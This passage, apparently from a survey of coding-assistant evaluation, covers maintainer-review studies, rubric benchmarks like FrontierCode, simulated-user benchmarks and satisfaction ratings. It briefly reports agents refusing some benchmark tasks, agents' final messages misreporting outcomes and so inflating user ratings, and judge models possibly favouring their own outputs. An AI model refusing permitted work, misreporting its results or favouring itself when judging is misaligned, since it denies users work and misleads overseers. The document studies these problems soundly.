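METR also found that, from one model to the next, the acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, which would mean that benchmarks increasingly overstate progress. The evidence is weak, because the difference had a standard error of 5.5 and was significant only at the 10% level. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR left out GPT-5 and kept only models that had been the best at their release. In scikit-learn, the acceptance rate rose faster than the test score.

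METR's estimates of time horizons have a similar problem. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' reviews. METR is confident that there is a large difference but couldn't confidently say how it is changing over time.

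#### How far the result goes

METR's finding that only one of 27 issues had a wrongly rejected patch measures something different from OpenAI's audit, which found flaws in 59.4% of the tasks it examined. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed and checked whether the tests could reject a correct solution. METR checked whether the tests had rejected an acceptable patch in a small, non-random sample. If METR's figure is too low, maintainers would have accepted more patches than it assumed, and the real gap is smaller than 24 points. The gap is unlikely to vanish, because maintainers rejected so many of the patches that passed the tests.

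The most important of the other limits METR lists is that the agents had only one attempt. In a real project, a maintainer who dislikes the style of a patch asks for changes, and a human contributor makes them. An agent could also make them, perhaps within minutes. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and expects that better instructions could fix many of the problems.

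The maintainers also had no continuous integration, the automatic checks that normally run on every pull request, because these no longer worked on such old versions of the code. METR instead told them that the patches had passed tests. The study covers one benchmark and one scaffold, and its newest model dates from September 2025. The size of the gap for models of late 2026 is unknown. The study shows that a resolve rate of 60% did not mean that an agent could resolve 60% of a project's issues without further work, even for the kind of small, clear bug that SWE-bench contains.

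### Benchmarks that try to score mergeability

Asking maintainers to review every patch from every new model would be slow and expensive. A newer group of benchmarks is meant to set out the maintainer's standards in advance. The most detailed is FrontierCode, from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks for 36 projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task.

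Every task has a list of criteria with different weights. Some are blockers, which a maintainer would insist on before merging, such as correct behaviour or not touching unrelated files. The others concern qualities such as readability. The patch passes if it meets every blocker, and then receives a score:

score = 0 if the patch fails any blocker; otherwise, the weight of the criteria it meets ÷ the total weight

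Suppose issue 412 had two blockers, correct dates (weight 5) and a useful new test (weight 3), and a readability criterion (weight 2). A patch that meets both blockers but is hard to read would score 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8. A readable patch that gets the dates wrong would score 0 because it fails a blocker.

Some of the checks address faults in older benchmarks. In one, a language model adapts the tests to the names that the patch uses, so that a solution is not rejected over the name of a function. This would have solved the `get_annotation` problem, although the model might adapt a test too generously. Another check runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code, where they have to fail. If an agent working on issue 412 wrote a test with a Berlin invoice, the test would pass on the broken code, which would show that the agent had not tested for the bug.

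Lu and colleagues describe a patch that works but scores 0 on FrontierCode. The task was to send all warnings through a new function. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The result on the screen is identical, but if somebody later changes the function, only the first line will change. Ordinary tests can't detect this. A maintainer would probably object, but in a real review one comment and a small correction would fix it. Like METR's study, FrontierCode gives the agent no chance to respond to feedback.

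In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 FrontierCode tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 54.6% on the hardest 100 in a revised version, FrontierCode 1.1. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) then introduced larger tasks with 43% more blockers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on these tasks, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%.

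Version 2.0 puts more weight on thoroughness, which means doing what a careful developer would infer without being told, such as fixing every instance of a bug when the request mentions only one. Suppose the invoicing program also makes the unnecessary second conversion when it exports to PDF. Deleting the conversion from the spreadsheet code, as the assistant proposed in issue 412, would leave the PDFs wrong. The developer's fix, which deletes the conversion at loading, would correct both exports.

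#### How much "mergeable" means

These scores do not estimate how many patches real projects would merge. Cognition reports that in 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the one the project merged, partly because reviewers found subtle errors in the originals. The benchmark's standard may therefore be higher than the projects' own. METR's human baseline showed that 68% was a good result in its study. *Introducing FrontierCode* gives no comparable score for ordinary human contributions, so it is hard to say how far 45.5% is below what a competent contributor would score.

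The grading's accuracy is also hard to check. Lu and colleagues state in one place that FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, and in another that it makes 81% fewer misclassifications than other leading benchmarks, which would include false negatives. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't tell which claim is right. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* takes its results from Cognition's leaderboard and labels the benchmark "Not enough info".

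Cognition has an obvious conflict of interest because it also competes on its own benchmark. In September, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised a new coding model that scored 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, within a point of Claude Fable 5.1. On version 2.0, SWE-2 fell to 23.9%, a steeper drop than most rivals had, but its lead over Kimi K3, the model Cognition built it from, stayed at about six points. That offers some reassurance that Cognition had not tuned SWE-2 to the older tasks in particular.

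Snorkel AI, which produces data for training and testing AI, has a similar project called *Senior SWE-Bench*. It counts "tasteful solves", which are judged by both tests of behaviour and measures of quality based on each codebase's conventions. An agent follows experts' instructions to write some of the tests after seeing the submitted solution, so the request can be as short and informal as a message from a colleague.

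In both benchmarks, programs and language models apply criteria that experts wrote beforehand, and no maintainer reads the individual patches. The criteria could miss a problem that a maintainer would notice, or fail a patch that a maintainer would accept. Researchers could find out by repeating METR's experiment with patches from these benchmarks, including some that failed.

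## Resolving issues in conversation with simulated developers

Developers who chat with an assistant rarely give it one complete description and get back one patch, as in SWE-bench. They start with a short request, look at the result, and then correct it or mention something they had forgotten. Researchers can't test an assistant by replaying recorded conversations, because a developer's second message depends on what the assistant did with the first. Several newer benchmarks therefore use a simulated user, a language model that plays the developer and responds to what the assistant does.

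### What developers leave out of their requests

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon et al., 2026) compared 718 opening requests from SWE-chat, the collection of real agent sessions, with 1,229 task descriptions from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. It sorted the information in each one into categories. For a bug, these are the problem, the desired behaviour, the steps to reproduce the bug, the user's environment, and anything else. In 88% of the real requests, developers stated only the problem, sometimes with a little context such as a link. The same was true of 7% of the benchmark descriptions.

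A benchmark-style description of issue 412 would give the invoice's due date, the date in the spreadsheet, the time zone and the version of the program. A typical chat request would be closer to "invoice export dates are wrong, fix it".

The researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite 381 benchmark descriptions in a casual style, keeping only the information that real requests usually contain. They left the hidden tests unchanged. All seven models resolved fewer tasks with the rewritten descriptions. Their resolution rates fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points, with a drop of 9.1 points for bug fixes and 3.7 for feature requests.

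The ranking also changed, with MiMo V2.5 Pro rising from fourth place to second, half a point ahead of Qwen3.7 Plus. The paper reports that the gap between these two models shifted by 3.7 points, but its averages imply a shift of only 1.5, so the new ranking is weaker evidence than the drop that all seven models showed.

In further experiments with four of the models, casual wording made no consistent difference to scores, and neither did leaving out the reproduction steps or the environment. Leaving the desired behaviour out of a bug-fix request lowered scores by 8 points on average. Yet only 5% of real requests stated the desired behaviour or, for a new feature, the reason for wanting it.

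The 6.4 points may overstate the drop for a typical benchmark task, because the researchers used only tasks whose original descriptions contained every category of information. These descriptions had the most information to remove. Each model also had to work from a single message. In a chat, it could have asked which date the spreadsheet should show, and the developer could have answered briefly. A benchmark has to include such exchanges to measure whether an assistant can recover from a sparse request.

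*Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), for example, makes its opening requests incomplete on purpose. A language model writes each request from the title of a GitHub issue and then checks that the request leaves out enough to require a conversation. The researchers had to revise 13% of the requests by hand.

### Conditions that would satisfy the person who asked

Code tests can't measure whether an explanation resolves an issue. *CodeAssistBench (CAB)* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) draws on 214 projects to collect 3,286 closed GitHub issues that maintainers had labelled as questions or requests for help. Instead of hidden tests, each issue has a list of satisfaction conditions, which state what an answer must achieve for the person who asked.

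Claude 3.7 Sonnet first filtered the issues by criteria such as whether somebody had clearly solved the problem and whether the issue's author had confirmed the solution. It then extracted the conditions from each thread. Its instructions were to describe the need rather than the method, in moderate detail. Naming a particular function would be too specific, and "a working solution" would be too general. A final check discarded any condition whose explanation did not point to evidence in the thread.

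For issue 412, a good condition would be that the exported date matches the due date in the invoice's time zone. "Delete the second conversion" would be a bad condition, because deleting the first conversion also fixes the bug.

The test itself has three roles:

- The simulated user posts the original question and asks follow-up questions until the conditions are met or ten turns have passed. Its replies are modelled on what people wrote in similar past threads.
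- The assistant under test plays the maintainer. It can search the project and run commands.
- A judge, also a language model, compares the conversation with the original thread and the conditions, and labels the help correct, partially correct or incorrect. If the issue requires a working build and the build fails, the answer is incorrect however good the explanation was.

The team paid 21 programmers to check the conditions for 70 issues. They judged 86.3% of the conditions accurate, but only 65.7% of the lists complete. For C++ issues, only 27% of the lists were complete. An answer can pass without meeting a need that isn't on the list, so incomplete lists seem more likely to favour models than to penalise them unfairly, which is what Kim and colleagues worry about.

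The best of six models, ChatGPT 4.1 Mini, was correct on only 16.5% of issues from projects created after November 2024, and on 29.1% of issues from popular projects of any age. To find out why the newer projects were harder, the researchers recreated 50 of their problems in synthetic projects that used only software versions Claude 3.7 Sonnet already knew. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 74% of the synthetic problems, compared with 11% of the real ones. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to unfamiliar versions. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also generated the synthetic projects, and had documented them much better than most real ones, so the experiment can't show how much each of these factors contributed.

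The automated judge is a bigger problem for the absolute scores. Two software engineers graded 310 answers and gave the same overall verdict on 75% of them. The judge agreed with one engineer on 66% and the other on 56%. These rates don't show whether the judge was too strict or too lenient, so the true success rate could be higher or lower than the published one.

*ReConMem* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a memory system for coding assistants on a newer release of the benchmark, which has 274 human-verified issues and human-reviewed conditions. The judge labelled 27.6% of conversations correct with the memory system, against 23.5% when the assistant received the full history. Human review should make the conditions more reliable, but one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both the user and the judge. If it mistakes a plausible explanation for a correct one, it may end the conversation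 satisfied and then label that conversation correct.

### Rebuilding developers from recorded sessions

CodeAssistBench starts from issue threads in which the assistant took no part. For *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started from 11,260 recorded sessions between developers and coding agents, about half of them from SWE-chat. They kept sessions with several user messages, a public project that they could restore to its earlier state, and a code change written mostly by the agent. Only 109 sessions, about 1%, became tasks. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about conversations in which the developer only wanted an explanation or wrote the fix alone.

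Each developer's first message opens the new conversation unchanged, but later messages may not fit. For example, "you forgot the PDF export" would make no sense to a new agent that had already fixed the PDFs. The researchers therefore worked out what the developer wanted from each message and what had prompted it. After every turn, the simulated user receives a summary of the agent's work and decides whether the same situation has come up. It stays silent by default, but it can ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement, or tell the agent to look at something outside the code.

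When the session ends, a language model inspects the code, runs checks, and marks each goal on a weighted list as met or not. The list is the same for every agent. A run counts as a success if the met goals make up at least 85% of the total weight. The benchmark also measures how much the developer had to intervene:

user correction = number of explicit corrections + 0.2 × number of nudges

A nudge is a message that expresses doubt without saying that anything is wrong, such as "are you sure about Berlin?" Two corrections and one nudge give a score of 2.2.

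Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 63% of its runs and needed the fewest corrections, 1.38 per run, while MiniMax-2.7 succeeded in 40% and needed the most, 2.17. Across the seven models, the correlation between success and corrections was −0.92. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that stronger agents need less steering. That is plausible, though an agent that makes more mistakes also gives the simulated user more to correct. Because the correlation is so strong, counting corrections also adds little to the ranking of the models.

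A success rate of 63% is better than it sounds, because only 73 of the 93 changes (78%) that the researchers could extract from the original sessions reached the threshold. About a third of the unmet goals were things that a code change can't do, such as explaining the cause of the bug to the user.

### UserSWE and the value of each turn

Issue 412 is adapted from UserSWE, a benchmark in which Wu and colleagues (a different team) run the hidden tests after every turn rather than only at the end. Of its 72 tasks, 50 come from existing single-turn benchmarks, and the agent gets up to five turns for each. The other 22 combine two linked issues from a project's history. The agent gets eight turns for these and receives the second issue only after fixing the first.

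#### What the simulated developer knows and says

Each task has an information pool, a fixed file of what the simulated developer may reveal. It contains a clear and a vague description of the symptom, a correct and a mistaken idea about the cause, and the same four items for the second issue if there is one. The team removes any names that appear only in the reference solution, so the developer can't give away the fix.

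If the agent asks a question, the simulated developer answers it. Otherwise, it reads the test results and reports the most serious remaining failure that a user could notice. It reports important missing behaviour only after the serious failures are fixed, and minor cases last.

How the developer puts this depends on one of eight personas. A persona describes the symptom clearly or vaguely, and takes one of four positions on its cause. For issue 412, the openings could look like this:

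| Symptom | No theory | Correct theory | Mistaken theory (two personas) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | "Invoices export with yesterday's date." | The same, plus "maybe we adjust for the time zone twice?" | The same, plus "maybe the spreadsheet template is broken?" |
| Vague | "Something's wrong with the export." | The same, plus "maybe we adjust for the time zone twice?" | The same, plus "maybe the spreadsheet template is broken?" |

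One of the two personas with a mistaken theory gives it up when the agent offers a reasonable objection. The other insists on a test, a reproduction of the bug, or a fact from the code.

The researchers estimated how common each persona is from 13,530 sessions in which a commercial coding assistant had changed code. Developers opened with a clear symptom and no theory of the cause in 53% of sessions, a vague symptom and no theory in 23%, a clear symptom and the correct cause in 19%, and a mistaken theory in fewer than 3%. Developers also changed style during a session, so the team draws a sequence of personas for each task in advance and uses the same sequence with every agent.

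#### Deciding whether the issue is resolved

Two language models from different companies, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, share the judging. One reads the test results, records what remains to be done and writes the developer's next message. The other reviews this and can rewrite it before it takes effect. They swap roles between tasks.

The reviewers rewrote 40.9% of the decisions, but a rewrite didn't always change the verdict. In one example, the reviewer kept the verdict, corrected the evidence for it, and removed details of the test from the message to the agent. If a test passes, the models can't overrule it.

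But they can ask for an equivalent pass if a test rejects a solution that works. This helps with unfair tests, such as one that requires a function to be named `get_annotation`. In one task, the agent had written a correct function to estimate a battery's charge from its voltage, but the test looked for it under a different name. The judge rewrote the test to find the function by its form and kept all 22 expected values.

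A rewritten test counts only if it passes on the agent's code and fails on the original code, the existing tests still pass, and the reviewer agrees that it checks the requested behaviour. The judges asked for at least one equivalent pass in 14.6% of runs, and just over half of the requests succeeded. Of the 62 that did not, 47 failed because the agent's code didn't pass the rewritten test or broke something else.

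#### The length-discounted pass rate

An agent that fixes the bug at once saves the developer more effort than one that needs five corrections. UserSWE therefore gives each task a score that falls with the number of turns. If *K* is the number of turns allowed and *k* the number used:

score = (*K* + 1 − *k*) ÷ *K* if all tests pass, and 0 otherwise

If an assistant is allowed eight turns and solves the task on the third, its score is (8 + 1 − 3) ÷ 8 = 0.75. If it is allowed only five, the same solution scores 0.6. The length-discounted pass rate is the average score over all tasks.

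A turn in which the agent doesn't change any code counts as half a turn. In a task with eight turns, an agent that asks one question and then fixes the bug has used 1.5 turns and scores 0.94. One that guesses wrong and then fixes the bug has used two and scores 0.88. Asking lowers the score less than a failed attempt does, but an agent that guesses right immediately scores highest. The formula doesn't account for how much work each turn takes, so a one-word reply lowers the score as much as a correction that took the developer an hour to work out.

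#### Why the order of the agents changes

UserSWE tested eleven agents, each a model with its own scaffold. The table shows the four with the highest discounted scores and the one with the lowest.

| Model | Resolved in 1 turn | Within 2 | Within 3 | Within 5 | Within 8 | Discounted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0% | 56.9% | 66.7% | 79.2% | 80.6% | 0.640 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.9% | 47.2% | 62.5% | 75.0% | 76.4% | 0.593 |
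| Grok-4.6 | 18.1% | 43.1% | 58.3% | 76.4% | 80.6% | 0.569 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 12.5% | 38.9% | 55.6% | 77.8% | 81.9% | 0.561 |
| Kimi K3 | 18.1% | 27.8% | 36.1% | 51.4% | 56.9% | 0.391 |

Claude Fable 5.1 did best after one turn, GPT-6-Astra after eight, and Claude Opus 5 on the discounted score. The one-turn figures look low partly because no agent can finish a two-issue task in one turn. Fable 5.1 solved 23 of the 50 tasks that could be finished in one turn. It also refused some tasks, which counted as failures.

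The ranking of the top agents is uncertain. GPT-6-Astra finished only one task ahead of Claude Opus 5, and the 95% confidence intervals for their discounted scores overlap (0.48 to 0.64 for GPT-6-Astra and 0.55 to 0.72 for Claude Opus 5). Kimi K3 had solved four more tasks than GPT-6-Astra after one turn, but after eight turns GPT-6-Astra was 18 tasks ahead. A single-turn test would therefore have ranked Kimi K3 higher, even though it made much worse use of the developer's feedback.

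The discounted score also distinguished agents better than the simpler measures did. Of the 55 pairs of agents, 17 differed significantly on it, compared with five on first-turn success and five on success by the end. It is not necessarily a better guide to which agent a developer should choose, because a developer who wants to hand over an issue and do something else cares about first-turn success, and one who is happy to keep talking cares about success by the end.

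### Does a simulated user behave like a developer?

All these scores depend on the simulated user responding roughly as a developer would. *SWE-Together* tests this most directly. It showed four people pairs of conversations, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and asked which was real. They picked the simulated one as real 46% of the time (95% confidence interval 40.5% to 51.6%), close to the 50% expected from guessing.

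This shows that the simulated messages are plausible, but a plausible message may still come at the wrong moment or omit something the real developer wanted. The simulator scored between 0.71 and 0.74 out of 1 for conveying the original users' requests, so some of what they had asked for was lost. The designers reply that the overall fidelity score was nearly the same for every agent, which is a reasonable defence of the ranking but not of the absolute success rates.

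Simulated users may also know more than real ones would. UserSWE's developer chooses the next complaint by reading the hidden tests. Suppose an agent fixes issue 412 by adding five hours to every date, which works for New York but not for Los Angeles. If a hidden test covers Los Angeles, the simulated developer will report the problem. A real developer with customers only in New York would probably close the issue. UserSWE's gains from extra turns may therefore depend on the simulated developer noticing every failure. Wu and colleagues spent 50 hours checking that a user could plausibly have written the simulated messages, but this doesn't show that a user would have noticed the problems.

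#### A developer who can be fooled

*SWE-Journey* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulated user that makes this kind of mistake. The user can run tests, but it decides for itself, in keeping with its persona, whether a piece of work is finished. Its confidence score changes after every turn, and if the score reaches zero, it gives up, as a real user might switch to another product.

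The benchmark has 30 long projects, each with about 20 smaller tasks, and runs the hidden tests whenever the simulated user believes a stage is complete. At those points, the best of thirteen models passed only 48% of the tests for the requested functions, so the simulated users were often satisfied with work that was far from finished.

The results depended heavily on the user's persona. The models passed 78.5% of these tests by the end of the session with a software architect, but 23.0% on the same projects with a user who couldn't code. Eleven models also received all the requirements in one message. They did worse that way than with the architect but better than with the other three personas, so talking to a user could help or hurt. UserSWE's cumulative success rates can't show such harm, because a session ends as soon as every test passes.

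Only part of the 55-point gap comes from how well the models understood a non-programmer. The architect's conversations averaged 26 turns and the non-coder's 14, so the non-coder may have left some functions unrequested or unchecked. Length doesn't fully explain the gap either, because new developers also talked for 26 turns and reached only 35.6%.

#### How much the choice of persona matters

Persona had a much smaller effect in UserSWE. The team ran four agents on the 50 single-issue tasks with a developer who was always clear and always right about the cause, then compared their scores with those from the changing personas. Three agents scored 0.020 to 0.076 higher with the ideal developer, while Kimi K3 scored 0.042 lower. The ranking of the four agents stayed the same.

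The two results are compatible because the benchmarks vary different things. UserSWE's personas differ in wording and theories but draw on the same pool of facts. SWE-Journey's personas also differ in how much they explain, how closely they supervise and how they check the work. SWE-Journey's main scores weight its four personas equally, so a version with mostly architects would give every model a much higher score.

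A smaller experiment, a pilot in *SWE-DIVE* (Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu, 2026), suggests how a vague user can cause trouble. An agent that received a complete issue fixed a bug with one line. When a simulated user asked for the same fix in vague terms, the agent fixed the bug but also rewrote other code, and ten tests that had passed before then failed. This was a single task, and over 11 tasks the success rates for the three types of user were similar.

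*PersonaChatBench* (2026) illustrates a different risk, that the code passes its tests but the user doesn't get what they wanted. It includes 46 of its 100 programming questions because this had happened with both models tried, and the other 54 because the code's correctness had differed between a persona and a neutral user in at least one run. The paper warns that its results do not show how common either problem is, since the questions were selected for showing them.

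#### When the judge is also a contestant

Language models tend to favour output from their own family, and SWE-Journey and UserSWE each test at least one model that also helps run the benchmark. GLM-5.2 simulates the user in SWE-Journey and ranked fourth of thirteen. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol help judge every UserSWE run, including their own, and ranked first and sixth of eleven.

In UserSWE, a model from another company must approve each model's decisions, and tests determine the verdict wherever possible. These safeguards make it hard for a judge to pass bad code. The judge could still favour an assistant when writing the simulated developer's next message, because a slightly more helpful hint can save a turn.

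The published review rates don't prove that the models are biased when they review their own runs, because a rewrite can be in the agent's favour or against it. As a reviewer, GPT-5.6-Sol rewrote 62.4% of decisions overall but only 45.3% of those about its own runs, the lowest rate for any agent. Claude Opus 5 rewrote 25.4% overall and 30.0% for its own runs. Because the two models swap roles between tasks, the team could learn more by running each task under both arrangements and comparing the scores.

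## What satisfaction ratings, sentiment and complaints measure

Besides simulating developers, researchers can ask real ones whether an assistant helped. If nobody asked at the time, researchers can search the developer's messages for thanks, frustration or a demand to undo a change.

### The case for asking the developer

The argument for trusting the developer's own judgement is short:

1. Help is always help to somebody, so it depends on what that person was trying to achieve.
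2. The developer who asked for help knows what that was.
3. The developer's judgement is therefore the best evidence of whether the assistant helped.

This argument is strongest for kinds of help that issue trackers measure poorly. A customer who gets a correct explanation instead of a patch can confirm that it settled the matter, and so can a maintainer whom an assistant has persuaded not to add a bad feature.

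The first premise is right, but an issue usually concerns several people. The patch for issue 412 that adds five hours to every date may please a developer whose customers are all in New York, but not the maintainer who has to support the code. A rating from the person who made the request measures only how much the assistant helped that person.

The second premise is also usually true, but it is too weak to support the conclusion. Developers can know their goal without knowing whether the assistant has reached it. The developer wants the spreadsheet to show 3 March, and a message from the agent that the bug is fixed doesn't prove that the spreadsheet now shows that date. The argument also needs the premise that developers can tell, by the time they give their rating, whether they got what they wanted.

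### Satisfied before checking

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) gives some reason to doubt that programmers' satisfaction with an answer shows it is correct. The researchers put 517 programming questions from Stack Overflow to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They checked the answers sentence by sentence and found incorrect information in 52% of them. Twelve programmers then compared ChatGPT's answers with answers from people. They preferred the human answers overall, but they chose ChatGPT's 35% of the time and overlooked the misinformation in its answers 39% of the time. Asked why they had preferred wrong answers, the programmers mentioned how comprehensive and well written the answers were.

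The error rate is out of date, and twelve people is a small sample. The programmers were also judging answers to questions from a website, whereas a developer with a broken program has a stronger reason to test an answer and can often do so within minutes. But a developer who rates an answer before testing it can judge it by little except how convincing it sounds, and newer models write at least as fluently as GPT-3.5 did.

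A newer experiment, *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), measured how ratings change when simulated users check the result. Nine models acted as agents and carried out 74 tasks in a web browser, such as ordering food, sending an email or comparing information from several sites. The benchmark doesn't cover coding. A language model played each user and rated the user's satisfaction from 1 to 5 after reading the agent's final message. If the task was supposed to change something on a website, the simulated user then saw what had actually changed and gave a second rating.

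When the agent had failed such a task, the average rating fell from 3.55 to 2.39 after the check. The simulated users believed that the agent had done the job in 56% of 800 failed attempts before the check and in 27% after it. The ratings also distinguished success from failure more accurately, with the AUC rising from 0.62 to 0.76, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Some of this fall is misleading, because the benchmark counted some attempts as failures even though the agent had done what the user asked. In one task, a user wanted to hire a freelancer but asked the agent to confirm the price before sending an offer. The agent prepared the offer and stopped. The user rated this 5 out of 5, but the benchmark's automatic check marked the task as failed because no offer had gone out. Li and colleagues examined 343 failed attempts in which the same model had done better with the benchmark's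 original wording, and found that the user had asked for such a stop in 138 of them. The ratings for these correct stops fell from 3.69 to 1.86. The first ratings were the better ones, because the simulated user still had the original instruction, which in the freelancer task called for sending the offer. In the other 205 attempts, the rating fell from 3.25 to 2.42, and this drop of about 0.8 points is a fairer estimate of what users learned by checking.

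The agent's own account of its work also seemed to affect the first rating. In 75 of those 205 attempts, the final message misreported the outcome, and the average first rating was 3.47, compared with 3.13 when the message was accurate. The gap is modest, but its direction is what one would expect if people who haven't checked the result rely on the agent's message.

All these ratings came from a language model simulating a user, so they are limited evidence about people. Two human annotators rated 990 of the same results and matched the simulated user's score exactly only about 37% of the time, though they were within one point almost 80% of the time. The simulated ratings are good enough to show that checking matters, but the size of the effect on real developers could be quite different.

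### Ratings from developers at work

Chen and colleagues studied real users of OpenHands rather than simulated ones. Whenever the agent finished working on a request, the chat window invited the user to rate its performance from one to five stars. The study covered more than 36,000 sessions by about 15,000 people. The researchers randomly assigned a version of the agent to each new conversation, so no model could score well merely because users had chosen it for easier work.

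Only about 5% of the sessions received a rating, which left 1,747 rated sessions with an average of 4.07 stars. To make use of the other 95%, the researchers developed a method named PULSE. They trained a statistical model to predict the rating from 15 features of a session, such as the user's tone, the number of messages and whether the agent had pushed code, meaning sent its commits to a shared repository. They then estimated the average satisfaction with each version of the agent as follows:

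estimate = average rating + λ × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions)

Suppose four sessions with one version received 5, 4, 5 and 2 stars, an average of 4.0. The model's predictions for those sessions also average 4.0, but its predictions for 80 unrated sessions average 3.6. The rated sessions were apparently a little better than usual. If λ is 0.5, the estimate is 4.0 + 0.5 × (3.6 − 4.0) = 3.8 stars.

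The model doesn't have to be accurate for this to work. If its predictions are always half a star too high, both averages of predictions rise by half a star and the difference between them stays the same. The value of λ depends on how closely the predictions follow the real ratings. If they don't follow them at all, λ is about 0, which leaves the plain average.

According to Chen and colleagues, adding the predictions to the ratings made the confidence intervals for differences between versions almost 40% narrower on average. For example, the interval for the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 was −4% to +12% with the ratings alone, and 2% to 8% in favour of the newer model with the predictions.

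That gain is surprisingly large. When unrated sessions greatly outnumber rated ones, the interval should shrink to about √(1 − r²) of its original width, where r is the correlation between predicted and actual ratings. The best model's correlation was 0.29 on sessions it was not trained on, so the interval should have become about 4% narrower. A 40% reduction would require a correlation of about 0.8. One possible explanation is that the model was trained on some of the ratings it later predicted, which would make its predictions look more accurate than they were. The comparison of the two Claude models depends on the narrower interval, so it is less certain than it appears. The finding that users were less satisfied with GPT-5 than with Claude Sonnet 4 is more certain, because the interval based on ratings alone runs from 1% to 14% lower satisfaction with GPT-5.

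#### Who leaves a rating

PULSE assumes that rated and unrated sessions come from the same population. Chen and colleagues checked this by comparing the two groups on all 15 features. Users who left ratings had sent noticeably more messages, but the other differences were small. The researchers conclude that silent users probably run into similar problems but choose not to leave ratings.

That is reassuring about the kinds of sessions that received ratings, but less so about the users' opinions of them. Of two users with nearly identical sessions, one happy and one annoyed, the happy one may be more likely to leave a rating. Suppose that half of 1,000 users are satisfied, and that 7% of the satisfied users and 3% of the dissatisfied ones leave a rating. The overall response rate is 5%, as in the study, but 35 of the 50 ratings come from satisfied users. Satisfaction then appears to be 70%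 instead of 50%, and a model trained on these ratings will overestimate it too.

Satisfaction ratings can still be used to compare two assistants if the ratings are equally biased for both. But if one assistant loses its unhappy users before they rate it, its ratings will be too high and the comparison will be misleading.

#### Stars, pushed code and benchmark scores

Sessions in which the agent pushed code had only slightly better satisfaction ratings than other sessions. The difference would be much larger if satisfaction and project outcomes measured the same thing. Satisfaction had a correlation of 0.117 with pushing code and 0.101 with committing it. Whether the agent pushed code therefore accounts for just over 1% of the variation in ratings (0.117² ≈ 0.014).

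Chen and colleagues treat these small correlations as a sign that ratings and objective outcomes agree. The two do tend to move in the same direction, but too weakly for either to replace the other. The relationship is weak partly because a user who only wanted an explanation can be satisfied without any code, and an agent can push code that the user later regrets. Most ratings were also high, which leaves less variation for outcomes to explain.

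GPT-5 mostly scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4 on the benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 overall. The disagreement was greatest for programs written from scratch, where GPT-5 scored 19% higher on the benchmark and users rated it 18% lower. For repairing failed automatic checks, GPT-5 did clearly better on both the benchmark and user ratings. Across the seven kinds of task, the correlation between benchmark differences and rating differences was −0.18 for these two models and +0.66 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. Neither correlation is reliable, because each is based on only seven points, some of which come from as few as 35 ratings. The evidence that users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 overall is much stronger than the evidence about which tasks caused that preference.

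The researchers suspect that users gave up earlier on GPT-5 than on Claude Sonnet 4. In rated sessions, users sent an average of 14 messages with GPT-5 and 19 with Claude Sonnet 4, and the agent pushed code in 45% of sessions with GPT-5 and 61% with Claude Sonnet 4. Yet GPT-5 seemed to make fewer mistakes. A language model that read the users' messages found evidence of unfinished work in 35% of GPT-5's sessions and 46% of Claude Sonnet 4's, and evidence that the agent had misunderstood the user in 18% and 28% respectively.

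One possible explanation for these results is that people who leave early have less opportunity to complain, so the assistant that annoyed its users more had fewer complaints on record. Another is that GPT-5 did make fewer mistakes but was less pleasant or useful to work with in ways that the 15 features didn't cover. Either way, someone who counted only complaints would have picked the model that users liked less.

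### Reading satisfaction from the developer's words

Few conversations are rated, but sentiment analysis software can judge whether the text of any conversation is positive, negative or neutral in tone. In principle, it could turn thousands of old conversations into satisfaction scores. Two studies applied sentiment analysis to ChatGPT conversations that developers had linked in GitHub issues, and got very different results.

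Das and colleagues found negative sentiment in 77.8% of 1,152 conversations and positive sentiment in the other 22.2%. They concluded that most conversations had left developers dissatisfied. Ehsani and colleagues found that about 16% of their 686 conversations were negative, 15% positive and 69% neutral. The samples were so similar that developers in one are unlikely to have been about five times as likely to be unhappy as those in the other.

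The methods explain much more of the gap. Das and colleagues used a language model trained on tweets and then on 4,423 posts from Stack Overflow. It gave each of the developer's messages a score, and the researchers combined the scores into a moving average that gives more weight to recent messages:

average after message *t* = α × score of message *t* + (1 − α) × previous average, where α = 2 ÷ (number of turns + 1)

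A conversation counted as positive if its final average was above zero and negative if it was below. Suppose the developer in issue 412 sends three messages. The first, "the exported date is wrong", scores −0.6. The second, "still wrong", scores −0.4, and the third, "thanks, that works", scores +0.4. With three turns, α is 0.5. If the average starts at −0.6, it goes to −0.5 and then to −0.05. The conversation counts as negative, although the developer has just thanked ChatGPT for solving the problem.

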